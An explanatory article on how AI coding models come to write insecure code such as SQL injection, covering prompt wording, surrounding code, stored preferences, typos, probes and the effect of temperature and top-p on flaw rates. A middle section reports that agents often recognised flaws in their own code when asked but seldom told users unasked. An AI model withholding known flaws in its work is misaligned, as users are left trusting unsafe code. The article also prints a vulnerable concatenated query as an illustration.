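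Access control governs who may see or do what. A vague prompt may not say who those people are, so the model has to guess. Injection flaws were about as common with the clearest prompts as with the vaguest. The rate dipped slightly for the fairly vague prompts, but this may not mean much. When Wang and colleagues reworded each prompt in two ways without changing its level of clarity, the rate moved by up to four percentage points.

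Their explanation is that joining strings is the simplest way to do an injection-prone task, and that clear instructions may steer a model towards it, but they didn't test this. The table suggests that describing the search function in more detail, including its inputs, outputs and special cases, would do little to prevent SQL injection. None of the prompts mentioned security, so the table can't show what happens when a request does.

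### The code already in the project

Existing code in a model's context also affects the probability of each token it writes. In training data, a concatenated query is probably more common in a file that already contains several others. A model that has learned this pattern should be more likely to concatenate when the surrounding code does.

Sun and colleagues isolated this effect in a backend experiment in which agents wrote a new application next to up to five finished ones. The agents didn't need these neighbours for the task, and the prompt didn't mention them. Each neighbour came in a secure and an insecure version, both of which passed the same functional tests. The agents also did every task without neighbours, as a baseline. They had to build each of the 24 applications in four frameworks, one each for Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, for a total of 96 tasks. The attacks covered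 seven kinds of flaw, including SQL injection.

The loss from insecure neighbours averaged 3.4 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share of working and secure programs by an average of 4.4 points, with the largest gain, 9.0 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent wrote 288 programs under each condition, so a drop of 3.4 points is about ten programs, which could easily be chance for a single agent. The average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbours is stronger evidence, especially since all three agents did better with secure neighbours and worse with insecure ones.

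The agents seem to have copied particular patterns instead of becoming less careful in general, because the results barely changed when the neighbours contained only kinds of flaw that didn't apply to the new application. An instruction to follow the structure and style of the existing services strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure neighbours, and doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure ones to 9.0 points. Compared with that instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code weakened both effects. The warned agents apparently relied less on the existing code's good patterns as well as its bad ones.

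Since SQL injection was not among the flaws that spread most, the effect on database queries may be smaller than these averages suggest.

Sun and colleagues also separately tested memory errors in C and C++, a very different kind of flaw from SQL injection. They removed a piece of security-critical code from real open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg, and asked agents to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. When the similar code lacked the check, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much larger than in the backend tasks, possibly because the agents had to read the surrounding code to fill the gap.

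Three of the agents in this second experiment then answered questions about flawed code they had just written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, they identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited other code with a similar flaw in 76.5% of cases. Agents rarely raised the problem unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and GPT-6 Astra warned the user about none of its own.

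The 69.9% is good evidence that these agents had knowledge they didn't use, because the question didn't hint at any particular flaw and an answer counted only if it named the right one. In the other 30% of cases, the agents may not have known better. Their explanations are weaker evidence, because a model produces an explanation after the code, and it may not describe what led to the code. Here the explanations agree with the experiment, in which changing the similar code was enough to change the results.

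Context can also come from earlier conversations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, told four chatbots to remember that the user preferred an insecure technique because it made debugging easier. When they requested code in new conversations, the flaw rate was between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points higher than without the stored preference, depending on the chatbot and programming language. The chatbots were following a stated preference, so these flaws don't show that they didn't know the safe form. But a user who has forgotten the remark may not realise it still affects the code. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers.

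### Small changes in wording

A change to the prompt can affect the security of the generated code even if the change has nothing to do with security. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) replaced a single letter, three letters or a whole token in prompts from CWEval, making 18 altered versions for every token in a prompt. Three open-weight coding models answered them at temperature 0, the setting at which a model in practice always picks the most likely token. With the original prompts, three repeated answers led to different test results in only 2 of 324 cases, so random variation can explain very few of the changes in test results with the altered prompts.

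One task was to write a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder, one of the three models, included a check that stops a malicious archive from writing files elsewhere. When a typo changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check. The model was the same in both cases, so the typo can't have removed any knowledge from it, but it changed the probabilities enough to produce a different program.

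Some alterations made the code safer, but more made it less safe. In Python, most alterations to a given prompt had no effect, but many tasks had at least a few that changed the result. The three models are older and weaker than today's leading models, which may be less sensitive to typos.

Sternfeld and colleagues also tested whether the outcome is settled before the model writes its first token. They trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict from the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt whether the resulting program would be both working and secure.

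They measured the probes' accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that led to a working, secure program than to a random prompt that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

Sternfeld and colleagues sorted 18 vulnerabilities into two groups. Input-handling flaws, where untrusted input reaches a sensitive place such as a web page or a database command, had a mean AUC of 0.753. Flaws that come from a poor choice of setting, such as a weak encryption method, had a mean AUC of 0.674. SQL injection, an input-handling flaw, had an AUC of 0.780, the third highest of the 18.

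They suggest that the fix for an input-handling flaw usually adds a step to the program, so the model commits to it early, whereas the choice of a setting depends on a single later token. SQL injection doesn't fit this explanation well, because a parameterised query changes the text of the command and the values passed to `execute()` but adds no step. Sternfeld and colleagues give much the same reason for the low AUC (0.640) of XPath injection, a similar flaw in searches of XML documents. It remains unclear why SQL injection scores so much higher.

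The probes predicted whether a program would both work and be secure, so part of their score may also have come from recognising prompts that lead to broken code rather than insecure code. The AUC of 0.780 shows that the model's state at the end of the prompt contains some information about the outcome, but the outcome could still depend a good deal on the choice point itself.

Although a typo can change the result, *SPLASH* (2026) suggests that repeated answers to the same prompt often vary little, even when the sampling is random. It covers 14,495 insecure but working programs, written by a range of models for 899 tasks. For 86% of these programs, all the other programs that the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature were insecure too. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced far fewer insecure programs than the open models, but their flaws also tended to recur when they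 repeated a task.

For such prompts, the unsafe version is the model's default. This could reflect missing knowledge or a strong habit, and we can't tell which from repeated sampling. The 86% also combines many kinds of flaw and gives most weight to the prompts that produce flaws most often. Over a hundred attempts, a prompt that always produces a flaw adds a hundred insecure programs to the count, while one with a 3% flaw rate adds about three. So prompts that only occasionally produce a flaw could be common and still account for a small share of the insecure programs.

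## How does temperature make one prompt produce different programs?

If a prompt has a flaw rate of 3%, most attempts produce a safe function and a few produce an unsafe one, even though the prompt and the model stay the same. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, and the temperature controls how strongly the odds favour the most likely token.

### From scores to probabilities

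Researchers call the model's score for a token its logit. Scores can be positive or negative, and a higher score means a likelier token. The software turns them into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

```
p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here `z_i` is the score of token *i*, and `T` is the temperature. The software divides each score by the temperature and raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of the result. It then divides each value by the total of all the values, so the probabilities add up to 1.

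Suppose a model has written `def search_products(conn,` and has to name the second argument. The only names with a realistic chance are `term`, with a score of 1.95, `query`, with 0.69, and `keyword`, with 0. Dividing these scores by a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Raising *e* to the power of each score gives about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%.

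A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score. Doubling a score squares the value in the next step, so 7, 2 and 1 become 49, 4 and 1. These add up to 54, which gives `term` a probability of 49/54, or about 91%. A temperature of 2 halves the scores, which replaces 7, 2 and 1 with their square roots: 2.65, 1.41 and 1. These values are much closer together, and the probability of `term` falls to 52%.

| Token | Score | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
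|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `term` | 1.95 | 99.8% | 91% | 70% | 52% |
| `query` | 0.69 | 0.2% | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| `keyword` | 0 | under 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 20% |

The three names stay in the same order of likelihood at every temperature, but the ratios between their probabilities change. `term` is 7 times as likely as `keyword` at a temperature of 1, 49 times as likely at 0.5 and 2.6 times as likely at 2. As the temperature rises further, all the probabilities approach the same value. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at a given point in a program, so a very high temperature tends to produce code that doesn't run.

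### Greedy decoding and top-p

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0 because it would divide by zero. Software usually handles 0 by choosing the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, it would always choose `term`.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely program. Suppose a model starts its answer with `import` 60% of the time and with `def` 40% of the time. After `import`, it can continue in ten ways that are about equally likely, while after `def` it always writes the same program. Each `import` program then has a probability of about 6%, and the `def` program has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding still starts with `import`, so it produces one of the 6% programs.

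Top-p also limits the random picks. It keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. In an example for app developers, Google uses three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the first two add up to the limit, so the software excludes the third. For the argument names at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 would drop `keyword` and keep `term` and `query`, which would then have probabilities of 78% and 22%. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of their probabilities.

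When someone sets both temperature and top-p, the result depends on which the software applies first. Google's example applies top-p first, then uses the temperature to choose among the remaining options. If the software applies the temperature first, a temperature of 0.5 raises `term` to 91%, which exceeds a top-p of 0.9, so `term` becomes the only option. At a temperature of 2, `term` and `query` add up to only 80%, so `keyword` also remains an option.

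### How an early token affects the rest

Most of the variation between programs is harmless. For example, a model could answer a request for a product search with this function:

```python
def search_products(conn, term):
    pattern = f"%{term}%"
    sql = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE ?"
    return conn.execute(sql, (pattern,)).fetchall()
```

On another attempt, it could write this:

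```python
import sqlite3

def search_products(db_path, keyword):
    """Return all products whose name contains the keyword."""
    try:
        with sqlite3.connect(db_path) as conn:
            sql = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE ?"
            return conn.execute(sql, (f"%{keyword}%",)).fetchall()
    except sqlite3.Error:
        return []
```

Both functions use a parameterised query and find the same products. They differ from the first token, which affects much of what follows. A program that starts with `import sqlite3` is likely to open its own connection, so its function takes the location of the database instead of an open connection. Opening a database can fail, which makes a `try` block more likely, and the model then has to generate code for what the function returns after an error.

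One unlikely token can make a whole series of different tokens likely, because the model computes new scores at every step from everything written so far. If the program had started with `from`, the model might have gone on to import SQLAlchemy, a library that can write the SQL for the programmer, and the function might have contained no SQL text. In the same way, a random pick can determine whether the query is safe.

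Small uncertainties also add up over the length of a program. Suppose a function contains ten points where the model gives one token 80% and another 20%, and the model is practically certain of every other token. If the ten picks don't affect one another, the chances are as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of the likelier token at each point | Chance of picking it all ten times | Chance that two attempts are identical |
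|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 55% | 31% |
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 2% | 0.3% |

So at a temperature of 1, the model would write its usual program only about one time in nine, even though the usual token is by far the most likely at every point. In real programs the picks affect one another, so these numbers show only how quickly variation builds up. Real code also varies a lot. In IOActive's test, which varied the temperature, 72.4% of files differed between runs. A difference in the text doesn't have to change what a program does, as the two search functions show.

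### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

A model at temperature 0 sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, even though greedy decoding involves no random picks. Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that even at 0.0, "the results will not be fully deterministic". Google lets programmers fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random picks, but promises only a best effort to return the same response.

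The differences start with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model's scores come from sums of thousands of numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the scores slightly.

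The calculations that a language model normally needs to produce text don't depend on which of a graphics chip's many cores finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the cores finish in an unpredictable sequence. When the company repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical down to the last digit.

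According to Thinking Machines, the same request can get slightly different scores mainly because the number of requests a server processes at once varies. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and for speed, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control, so a request's scores can differ between the afternoon and the night.

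A tiny change matters only when two tokens are almost tied, because it can then reverse their order. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The responses must have diverged again later, because the most common text appeared only 78 times.

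The company then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26.

A simple search function is much shorter than 1,000 tokens, so it has fewer places where a near-tie between tokens could change the text. Sternfeld and colleagues suspected that the same kind of rounding caused the few cases where repeated answers at temperature 0 led to different test results. Because these cases were so rare, rounding probably has little effect on the security of short programs.

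### Repeatable code can still be unsafe

A low temperature makes a model more consistent, whether its usual program is safe or not. If the program it writes by greedy decoding contains SQL injection, nearly every program it writes at a low temperature will too.

The results of Sternfeld and colleagues at temperature 0 show how common flaws can be in repeatable code. Their Python tasks covered 25 kinds of flaw, and three coding models answered each one with its original, unaltered prompt:

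| Model | Working programs | Working and secure | Flawed share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 88% | 56% | 36% |
| CodeLlama | 76% | 40% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 83% | 39% | 53% |

So more than a third of each model's working programs failed their security test, and more than half of DeepSeek-Coder's did, even though repeated answers almost always gave the same test results. Repeatable answers can therefore easily be insecure. These percentages aren't estimates of how often a current model writes SQL injection flaws, because the benchmark's tasks were chosen for being prone to security flaws and the models are not among today's best.

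A programmer who finds a flaw at temperature 0 can usually reproduce it and check whether a new prompt removes it. A safe result is less informative because it applies only to that exact prompt, and even a typo can change the outcome.

### Who sets the temperature?

Someone who uses a chatbot in a web browser normally gets whatever temperature the company has chosen. Programmers have traditionally had more control because they can use an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's API, a request could set any temperature from 0 to 1. Anthropic recommended values near 0 for analytical tasks and near 1 for creative ones. The default was 1.0, so a programmer who wanted consistent code had to set a lower temperature.

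Coding tools can also set the temperature without the user knowing. For example, the code editor Cursor stopped working with Claude Opus 4.7 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because the editor was still sending a temperature, which the model no longer accepted. Cursor's support staff explained this in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

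Many current models no longer let programmers change the temperature:

| Company | Models | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | programmers must leave it out, or the request can fail |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | the model still appears to accept it |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | programmers must leave it out |
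| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | programmers can use it only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | the software ignores it |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to omit the sampling parameters temperature, top-p and top-k. The company's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause an error. Anthropic had already applied this restriction to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, where any non-default value made a request fail.

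Sonnet 4.6 seems to be an exception. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), its text might lack the company's watermark if a request sets a temperature other than the default, which implies that the model accepts such requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 also has more flexible rules than its successor. A request to that model can set either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to AWS's *Request and Response* documentation.

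OpenAI's rule depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. Users described similar limits with GPT-5 in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One reported that two of the smaller models accepted only a temperature of 1, while another found that the chatbot version still let users set the temperature.

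Google made its change on 21 July 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash still accepts a request with a temperature of 0, but the number has no effect. Because there is no error, a programmer may believe that the setting has made the answers repeatable. As the software developer Vincent Schmalbach has pointed out, a successful request doesn't show that an application still behaves as before, so its developers have to test the answers.

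A fixed temperature can be above 0. Anthropic's default used to be 1.0, and if it still is, its newest models sample from their probabilities without sharpening them. Two identical requests for a search function can then produce different programs, and the programmer can't reduce the variation by lowering the temperature. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic recommends using the prompt to guide the model instead. Programmers can often also choose how much a model reasons, but this doesn't make the picks less random.

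Reasoning can also introduce variation. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens before it starts on the function, and the software samples those tokens too. One attempt might consider a particular database library and another might not, so the attempts can diverge before either contains a line of code.

Advice to set the temperature to 0 for safer or more consistent code therefore no longer applies to many leading models. It still applies to older models, to models that accept a temperature when reasoning is off, and to open-weight models, which people can run at any temperature.

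## Why does a moderate temperature produce an occasional flaw?

When a model samples at a moderate temperature, each attempt has a small chance of producing the less likely form of the query. Even if the safe form is much more likely, the model will eventually write the unsafe one given enough attempts. The flaw rate depends on the temperature and on how much more likely the safe form is. In the simplest case, where a single token decides between the two forms, a short formula gives this rate.

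### The token after LIKE

Suppose a model has written a search function up to this point:

```python
def search_products(conn, term):
    sql = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE 
```

The string starts with a plain quotation mark and contains no visitor input yet, so the query can still become safe or unsafe. The next token is realistically either a question mark or an apostrophe.

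Once the model has written the question mark, the program will work only if it also supplies a value for that placeholder, so the model will almost certainly bind the search term.

After the apostrophe, the search term has to get into the quoted pattern somehow, and a placeholder doesn't work inside quotation marks. That makes concatenation nearly certain:

```python
    sql = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE '%" + term + "%'"
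    return conn.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

There are exceptions, because the safe `'%' || ? || '%'` and the faulty `'%?%'` also start with an apostrophe.

The choice can also come earlier. If the string starts with `f"`, the model will probably paste something into it, although `f"... LIKE ?"` would still be safe.

### Do single tokens really decide the outcome?

Researchers have found such tokens in other kinds of text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for them in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks, such as maths problems and short stories, and had the model answer each question by greedy decoding. They then went through each answer token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted it for the original and had the model finish the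 text 30 times.

In one question, the model had to identify an actress. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the likely answer changed at an opening bracket. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% in a coin-flipping task to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. None of the tasks involved programming.

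The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft model, gives a way to measure how much a token matters. It compares the probability of a correct answer just before the token with the probability just after it, and calls tokens that cause a sharp change "pivotal". The same measure would work for security. If a function has a 5% chance of ending up with SQL injection before the token after `LIKE`, an apostrophe might raise that to 95% and a question mark might lower it to nearly zero. (These percentages are illustrations, not measurements.)

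The evidence for code is less direct. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, collected 803 security fixes from public projects, 204 of them for SQL injection in Python. They compared each program before and after its fix, and treated the changed code as decisive for security and the rest as neutral. Using this distinction to train a model towards secure code worked better than treating every token alike. In one of their SQL tasks, which stores a user's message, the unsafe program joins the username and message to the command with plus signs, while the safe one uses placeholders.

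In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to give each token a security score between 0 and 1. In an example with SQL injection, ordinary tokens scored above 0.6, but the score fell to almost zero at `+ user_id +`, where the program inserts the input into the query. The flaw becomes visible there, but it may have become likely earlier. In their example, an apostrophe comes just before the plus sign, and by then a safe query was already unlikely.

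Huang and colleagues also scored tokens by how often they appeared in secure and vulnerable code. Most scored close to zero. The lowest score went to `format`, a Python command for pasting values into text, and `(f`, which can begin a formatted string, also scored below zero. But `sql` scored below zero too, even though it also appears in safe queries, so a low score doesn't prove that a token causes a flaw.

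High uncertainty at a token might indicate a choice point. *EARL* (2025) reports that in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, uncertainty was concentrated at tokens that control what the circuit does and when, while tokens dictated by the grammar were almost certain.

However, a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to security flaws. *SPLASH* ranked the statements in 4,091 insecure programs by how unsure the model was when writing them. The vulnerable statement came first in only 5% of programs, compared with 9% for a random order. One likely reason is that the model often strongly favours the unsafe form. Another may be that a single uncertain token is hard to notice in a statement whose other tokens are nearly certain.

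### The flaw rate at one choice point

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the choice point, that one always leads to a safe query and the other to an unsafe one, and that every program works. The flaw rate is then the probability of the unsafe token. If the safe token has the score `z_safe` and the unsafe one `z_unsafe`, the softmax formula gives:

```
flaw rate = exp(z_unsafe / T) / (exp(z_unsafe / T) + exp(z_safe / T))
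```

Dividing the top and bottom by `exp(z_unsafe / T)` leaves only the difference between the two scores, `d = z_safe − z_unsafe`:

```
flaw rate = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T))
```

The safe form's lead, *d*, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the safe token's probability to the unsafe token's (the log-odds) at a temperature of 1. A lead of 3 means the safe token is about 20 times as likely as the unsafe one, because *e*³ is about 20. A negative lead means the unsafe token is more likely.

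Temperature changes these odds by raising them to the power of 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 20 to 1 become about 400 to 1, and at 0.2 they become more than 3 million to 1. At a temperature of 2, they shrink to about 4.5 to 1. The table gives the resulting flaw rates for two invented leads, one favoring safe code and one favoring flawed code. These rates are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

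| Temperature | Flaw rate if the safe form leads (*d* = 3) | Flaw rate if the unsafe form leads (*d* = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 99.99997% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 88% |

With a lead of 3, the flaw almost never occurs at a temperature of 0.2. At 0.7 it occurs in about one program in 74, and at 1.0 in about one in 21. The model, the prompt and the scores are the same in every row.

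With a lead of −3, a low temperature makes the flaw nearly certain, and a higher temperature makes it less common. The rule for a choice between two tokens is that **raising the temperature moves the flaw rate towards an even split**. If the safe form is more likely, the rate rises towards 50%. If the unsafe form is more likely, it falls towards 50%. The slope of the formula confirms this:

```
change in flaw rate per unit of T = (d / T²) × flaw rate × (1 − flaw rate)
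```

Everything on the right side of the equation except *d* is positive, so the sign of *d* alone determines whether the rate rises or falls as temperature increases. If *d* is zero, the rate is 50% at every temperature above 0.

This rule reconciles two explanations that seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues argue that a low temperature helps by keeping the model away from unlikely continuations, which are often vulnerable. Lee and colleagues argue that a high temperature helps by bringing out secure patterns that are rare in the training data. The first explanation fits prompts where the safe form is more likely, and the second fits prompts where the unsafe form is more likely. Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) saw both effects in one experiment in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*. At higher temperatures, SQL injection in Python became more common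 and a memory error in C became less common. They suggested that the training data contained more examples of the memory error than of SQL injection.

The lead depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a small change in wording can alter it. If a typo changes the lead from 0.2 to −0.2, the flaw rate jumps from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding, but only rises from 44% to 56% at a temperature of 0.8. When Sternfeld and colleagues repeated their test of altered prompts at 0.8, similar numbers of flaw types were affected as at 0. Some of the alterations must therefore have shifted the probabilities much more than in this example, because changes this small would have had much less effect at 0.8 than at 0.

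### Repeated use

A rate of 1.4% may seem low, but people often ask for many functions. If each attempt has a flaw rate of *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 are safe is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The chance of at least one flaw is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^20
```

With the invented lead of 3, the chance that at least one of 20 generated search functions contains the flaw is about 5% at a temperature of 0.5, 24% at 0.7, 62% at 1.0 and 92% at 1.5. The chance is 62% at a temperature of 1.0 even though each function is about 95% likely to be safe. A company that generated 1,000 functions could expect about 47 with the flaw at a temperature of 1.0, about 14 at 0.7 and two or three at 0.5.

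Researchers use the same reasoning to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a programming task succeeds. Each attempt must be generated afresh from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper criticises benchmarks that count each test passed by a single program as if it were a separate attempt. In its simulation, this raised scores of 0.00 to 0.12 to above 0.95.

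Twenty functions that a model writes in separate conversations are independent attempts, but twenty queries in one project are not, because the model has the earlier queries in its context when it writes the later ones and will tend to repeat their style. Flaws would therefore cluster, with many projects containing none and a few containing several.

### More than two ways to write the query

In practice, a model often has more than two likely tokens to choose from. Python has several ways to paste a value into a string, including plus signs, `format`, the percent sign and the `f` prefix, and a model may split its probability among them. Suppose the safe form has one spelling with a probability of 40% at a temperature of 1, and the unsafe form has four spellings with 15% each, all starting with different tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the safe spelling because its first token is the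 most likely. But at a temperature of 1, 60% of the programs use one of the unsafe spellings.

At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares the probabilities. The safe spelling then has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and the four unsafe ones have a combined weight of 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the flaw rate is 0.09/(0.16 + 0.09), or 36%. The next table shows this case and its reverse, again with illustrative numbers.

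| Temperature | Flaw rate with one safe spelling (40%) and four unsafe (15% each) | Flaw rate with one unsafe spelling (40%) and four safe (15% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 71% | 29% |

The rule about an even split no longer holds exactly. As the temperature rises, all five spellings approach the same probability, so the flaw rate in the first case approaches four in five instead of one in two. It passes 50% at a temperature of about 0.7. The direction of the change now depends on which group has the higher average score, with each spelling weighted by its probability within its group. If the safe group has the higher average, the flaw rate rises with temperature, even when most programs are already unsafe.

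A programmer who tested the first prompt only at a temperature of 0 would find no flaws, but could then get them in most programs at a temperature of 1. The change is much smaller in the two-token case, where a safe form chosen by greedy decoding keeps a probability above one half at every temperature.

Top-p can have the opposite effect and eliminate the flaw. With two tokens, a lead of 3 and a temperature of 1, the safe token has a probability of 95.3%. If top-p is 0.95, the safe token reaches the limit alone, so the software discards the unsafe one and the flaw rate drops from 4.7% to zero. With a lead of 2.9, the safe token has a probability of 94.8%, so the software keeps both tokens and the flaw rate is 5.2%.

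A small change in temperature can have the same effect if the software applies temperature before top-p. With a top-p of 0.95 and a safe token that leads by 3, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.05 lowers the safe token's probability to 94.6%, so top-p no longer excludes the unsafe token and the flaw rate rises from zero to 5.4%. If the unsafe token leads by 3 instead, the same top-p at a temperature of 1 discards the safe token, so every program has the flaw. Huang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95, so their results for a given temperature may differ from what the model would produce without that limit.

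### Several choice points

A search function with filters for name, category and price and a choice of sort order has at least four places where the model could paste in the visitor's input. If each place has a flaw rate of 4.7% and the model's choices are independent, the chance of at least one flaw in the function is 1 − 0.953⁴, or about 18%. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of at least one flaw is about 5%.

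In practice, the picks affect one another. After a model writes `name LIKE ?`, it becomes more likely to write `category = ?` on the next line. If the first pick determined all the others, the flaw rate would stay at 4.7%. So with these invented numbers, the rate for the whole function would be between 4.7% and 18% at a temperature of 1.

The model may also prefer safe code in some places and unsafe code in others. For example, it could favour placeholders for values but paste in the name of the sort column, where a placeholder doesn't work. At a low temperature, it would then write safe filters and an unsafe sort order nearly every time, so the function would nearly always be vulnerable.

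Bigelow and colleagues found that small chances add up in long answers. They estimated the probability that none of the tokens sampled in an answer would substantially change the odds of the possible outcomes. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. A short function has fewer tokens than most of those answers, so it may be more stable.

### Reasoning before the code

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the deciding token may come long before the query. For example, if the reasoning includes the sentence "But the search term comes from the user, so I should use a placeholder", the model is much more likely to write the safe form.

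*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) examined where two small reasoning models were least certain while answering maths and science questions. The most frequent tokens at these points were words such as "so", "but", "perhaps" and "if", which often came where the reasoning could continue in more than one direction. Whether a model samples a word like "But" could therefore affect how it writes a search function, though the study didn't test programming.

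A worked example shows how temperature acts in two places. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the reasoning mentions SQL injection in 80% of attempts. After a mention, the safe form leads by 6, and otherwise it leads by only 1. The flaw rate is then 0.2% after a mention and 27% without one, and the overall rate is:

```
0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 5.6%
```

Nearly all the flawed programs come from attempts in which the reasoning never mentioned the danger. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of such attempts falls from 20% to 6% and their flaw rate falls from 27% to 12%, so the overall flaw rate drops to 0.7%. These numbers are illustrative, and the example overstates how much mentioning the danger helps, since models sometimes mention security and still write a flawed program.

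If the reasoning usually doesn't mention the danger, and the unsafe form is more likely than the safe one as a result, a low temperature instead makes the flaw more frequent, because the model fails to mention the danger more consistently.

### Why averages hide the effect

Published tests usually report an average over many prompts, and that average can stay the same while the rate for every prompt changes. Suppose a benchmark has ten prompts, and the safe form leads by 3 logits in five of them while the unsafe form leads by 3 in the other five. At a temperature of 0.2, the first five prompts almost never produce a flaw and the other five almost always do. At 1.5, the flaw rates are 12% and 88%, so the average is 50% at both temperatures.

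If the safe form is more likely for nine of the ten prompts, the average flaw rate rises from 10% at a temperature of 0.2 to 14% at 1.0 and 20% at 1.5. At 0.2, almost all the flaws come from the tenth prompt, and lowering the temperature further would not reduce them. The rise in the average therefore doesn't mean that temperature has a modest effect on every prompt.

He and Vechev saw this pattern in an older code model. A low temperature made individual tasks either fully secure or fully insecure, but the average across tasks hardly changed with temperature. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) reports that temperature had no significant effect on flaws in browser extensions, but it may still have had large effects on individual prompts.

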